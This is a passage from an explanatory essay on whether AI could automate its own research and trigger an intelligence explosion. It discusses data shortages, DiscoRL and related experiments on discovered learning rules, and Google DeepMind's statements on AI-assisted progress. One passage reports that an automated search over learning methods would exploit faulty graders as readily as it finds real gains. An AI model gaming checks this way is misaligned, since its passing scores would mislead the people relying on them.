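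It claims that both problems would slow the explosion without stopping it from accelerating. In its example, the step from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI would take 4 months without a shortage of data, and the next step, to superintelligence, would take 1 month. If the shortage made each step 50% longer, they would take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second step would still be four times as fast as the first.

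This arithmetic depends on the delay being the same at each step. Suppose that each step would normally take a fraction *s* of the time of the one before, and that the factor by which the shortage lengthens a step grows *g*-fold from one step to the next. Each step then takes *s* × *g* times as long as the previous one, and progress accelerates only if

*s* × *g* < 1.

In Forethought's example *s* is 0.25, so the delay factor would have to quadruple at every step to stop the acceleration. If *s* were 0.8, 25% growth per step would be enough. The claim is therefore safe if the explosion would otherwise be very fast, but much less safe if it would barely accelerate.

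The delay would probably grow at first. After one invention, most human writing about AI is still useful, but little of it would be after AI systems had replaced the architecture, the programming languages and the research methods. The growth should end once human writing stops being useful. On the other hand, Forethought says data may already get a little harder to improve each year as they approach the level of the best experts. If so, this has been slowing progress all along, and the slowdown would end once AI passed that level. Forethought would be surprised if the two problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

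Forethought takes a different limit more seriously. Some methods work much better in larger training runs, and training runs can't grow much while the number of chips is fixed. Forethought's forecasts depend on *r*, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when researchers double their total effort, and the explosion accelerates only if *r* is above 1. Algorithmic progress might have been half as fast without growing compute. If so, an estimate of 1.5 for *r* would fall to 0.75, and there would be no explosion. Forethought counts this as a compute limit, but it is partly a data limit too, because larger runs also need more text.

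One reader of Forethought's newsletter questioned the order of the steps. Good researchers develop a sense of which ideas are promising, and they have to keep updating it from a few results as the field moves. If that takes human-like sample efficiency, AI would already need the learning method that the explosion is supposed to find before the explosion could start. Forethought partly answers this in its footnotes. People would keep doing the work for which there are few data, and without people, AI systems could partly make up for poor judgement with constant testing. It is hard to say whether that would be enough. Ho and Whitfill conclude in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

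### What if the data do not exist?

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, thinks better learning methods would not solve the problem. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he argues that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that for most work developers have nothing for them to practise on. Like Depue, he holds that no gain in sample efficiency can make up for data that don't exist.

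Much has been written about most jobs, but Reed argues that this writing describes the work without recording anyone doing it. Programming is the exception, because a program is itself text. He compares training a model on descriptions to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. His example is the card game *Dominion*. Strategy advice for it is plentiful online, and a model can write convincing advice of its own, but Anthropic's Claude isn't very good at playing it.

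Reed also asks how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed. He guesses that reaching today's level would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most occupations are now in the position programming would be in without the internet.

That is a good argument against expecting a model to do every job as soon as AI research is automated. It is a weaker reply to Forethought, which agrees that the records don't exist and proposes to create them. Even without those records, data on related skills are partly useful, and a better learning method would presumably get more out of them.

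The two sides disagree more about time. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, developers would need months of recordings to begin, the first attempt would fail, and learning to use this new kind of data would take longer still. He expects such delays to add several years. Sceptics also cite self-driving cars, which, according to Transformer, followed a similar path to AlphaZero but took decades instead of hours to develop because safety limits the speed of each round of learning. Driving is an extreme case, since beginners' mistakes are deadly in few jobs, but a factory or a hospital would impose similar limits.

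Reed doubts that simulation can fill the gap, partly for a reason he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. Whether a product is good depends on what millions of customers choose, and that information doesn't exist until they can choose. He gives a smaller example from *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the plan is worthless within minutes of playing against other people.

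People face the same limit, though. A new company has to sell something to find out whether anyone wants it. Hayek's point implies that no AI system could know the answer in advance, but not that an AI system would need more feedback than an entrepreneur does.

Reed also objects to step 3, and this objection is harder to answer. AI researchers in a data centre would have to judge which learning method was best, and their tests might mislead them. He says that on a well-known set of programming tasks, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. A search over learning methods would exploit such faults as readily as it would find real improvements. Reed thinks that choosing a good method for learning on the job requires a varied set of real problems, and adds that evolution worked this way.

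Forethought thinks human learning developed for a narrow way of life and transferred anyway, while Reed thinks evolution needed diverse problems. If Reed is right, organisations with records of real work have more bargaining power than they realise, and AI developers may have to enter industries one at a time to get the data. Researchers can test part of the disagreement by having a computer discover a learning method on some tasks and then trying it on others.

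### A learning rule from 103 games

The best-known test is DeepMind's DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) described in the journal *Nature*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people write the formula that turns an agent's experience into changes to its weights. DiscoRL replaces the formula with a second neural network, the meta-network. The discovery process works in a loop:

1. A large population of agents plays games, with each agent in its own environment.
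2. The meta-network receives each agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets: how likely the agent should have been to choose each action, and what it should have predicted.
3. Each agent's weights change to bring its outputs closer to the targets.
4. The system measures how well the agents now play, and calculates how a change to the meta-network would have made them play better.

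The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first the agents learn nothing useful from its targets. Step 4 gradually improves the targets using a gradient that runs back through the agents' own learning. This gradient gives the outer loop much more detailed feedback than natural selection gets, or than researchers get from a single score at the end of a trial.

Some of the predictions that DiscoRL's agents make have no meaning assigned in advance, unlike those in a method such as Q-learning. The discovered rule gave them meaning. Some came to indicate that a large reward was coming, or that the agent would soon be less certain what to do.

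Oh and colleagues first ran the process on 57 Atari games, which produced a rule called Disco57. They used it to train new agents on two collections of games not used in the discovery, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added both collections to the training set and discovered a new rule, Disco103. They tested both rules on three more games not used in either discovery: Crafter, a survival game; NetHack, a complicated dungeon game; and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Across the benchmarks, the discovered rules beat or were competitive with the best existing methods. They also worked for agents with many more weights than those used in discovery.

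This is good evidence for Forethought's premise, and better than Forethought's own three examples, because the researchers chose the test games without knowing how the rule would perform on them. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) had already found that a rule learned only from toy environments could train agents on Atari games with some success.

But the result also supports Reed and Ngo. Performance improved with the number, diversity and complexity of the training environments, and with the total amount of experience. The number of environments was not enough on its own. When the team ran the process on 57 simple tasks set on small grids, under the same conditions as for Disco57, the resulting rule did significantly worse on Atari than Disco57. So the search for a learning method also needed good environments, and people had designed all 103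 of them.

DiscoRL also doesn't test whether a machine can find a learning method with human-like sample efficiency. During discovery, DeepMind's agents trained for between 20 million and 200 million steps. Even if a step is a single frame of the game, the shortest run was about 50 times as long as the two-hour Atari test allows. The process selected rules that led to high scores after long training, and nobody has shown what it would find if the agents had only two hours of play.

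The search itself took fairly little compute. According to Gaspard's *GREMLIN* (2026), Disco57 reached its best version after about 600 million steps per Atari game, the equivalent of three ordinary 200-million-step training runs, and Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 Google-designed processor cores.

### Can random games replace designed ones?

If better rules need more environments, a developer might generate the environments automatically. Gaspard, an independent researcher, tried this by using random neural networks as games. Each game lasts 128 steps, and its state is a list of 32 numbers. At each step the player picks one of four actions, one random network computes the next state, and others determine the reward. Many of these games are useless for learning, so Gaspard kept only those in which an ordinary learning method beat simple strategies such as repeating one action, and chose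 16 for discovering rules.

The process started from random weights and ran for 225 million steps. Gaspard then froze the rule, used it to train new agents on six human-designed games and control tasks, and compared it with the same rule before discovery, DeepMind's Disco103, and DQN, the hand-designed method from 2015. Higher scores are better, so among negative scores the one closest to zero is best.

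| Task | Rule before discovery | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.42 | 3.48 | 1.55 | 9.18 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Gaspard's rule improved on all six tasks, so training on meaningless games did give it some general ability to learn. But it did worse than DQN on every task. On four new random games like those it was trained on, it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. This could mean that the random games pose too narrow a range of problems, as Reed would expect. However, Disco57's discovery process had about 150 times as much experience, and Gaspard couldn't afford to test whether more training would have closed the gap with DQN on the six tasks.

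The table isn't a fair test of Disco103. DeepMind discovered the rule using larger agents that learned from images for much longer, while Gaspard used small networks and four million steps. Even so, a rule that does so well in DeepMind's tests lost to DQN on four of Gaspard's six tasks.

Disco103 has also had mixed results when an agent has to work with a partner that is learning too, a setting further from its origins. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) compared it with MAPPO, a hand-designed method for teams. In the cooking game *Overcooked*, agents trained with MAPPO scored 18.5 with the partners they had trained with, but 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Disco103's agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners.

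In a short navigation exercise, a Disco103 team's score rose by 1.07. But when Luo and Li paired the trained agent with its partner from before training, the score was 0.12 lower than the team's original score, so the gain came from changes in the partner and from habits the pair developed together. After eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO on this task.

### Language models that write learning algorithms

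Other researchers have language models rewrite the code of a learning algorithm, keep the versions that do well, and repeat. This is closer to what Forethought expects AI researchers to do. *RLDISCOVER* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) started from three standard algorithms and tested the rewritten versions on tasks such as simulated walking, driving and handling objects. It improved all 26 combinations of algorithm and task, with median gains of 32% to 84% depending on the algorithm.

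Those figures depend heavily on the starting point. When Li and colleagues repeated the search on nine of the tasks, starting from strong open-source code, the median gain was only 2.6%. Most of the earlier improvement was probably catching up with what people already knew. Some of the discovered programs did work on tasks that the search hadn't used, and separate searches often arrived at similar changes, such as a way of scoring errors that is less sensitive to extreme values.

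Feedback in this kind of search also takes a lot of computation. Fully testing 230 candidate programs would have taken about 1,330 hours on a graphics processor. Li and colleagues cut this to 87 hours by giving most candidates a short trial and fully training only a few finalists. The scores were very noisy. On a task of picking up and placing an object, the same program scored 2.9, 2,887 and 3.9 in three runs that differed only in their random starting conditions.

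*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) applies a similar approach to language models. AI agents started from GRPO, the reinforcement learning method DeepSeek used for its reasoning model, tested 64 alternatives, and found changes that substantially improved mathematical reasoning. Mathematics has checkable answers, so the result is little evidence about the work Reed worries about, where the score can't be trusted.

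### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Google DeepMind has given two rather different answers. In October 2026, it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more compute and organisational investment. This account of the findings comes from the news site Decrypt and appeared around the time of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

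In an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI systems helping scientists design, train, debug and improve their successors. That is much weaker than the explosion in step 2, where AI systems would do most of the research.

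Both statements could be true. By Forethought's rough method, an AI system that doubled the amount of research work would speed up software progress by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. If software accounts for half of all progress, total progress would be only 1.2 times as fast. The company would welcome this gain, but it would be hard to see in an index over a few months. In October, about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute, so its AI systems, working alone, were probably far from matching its researchers.
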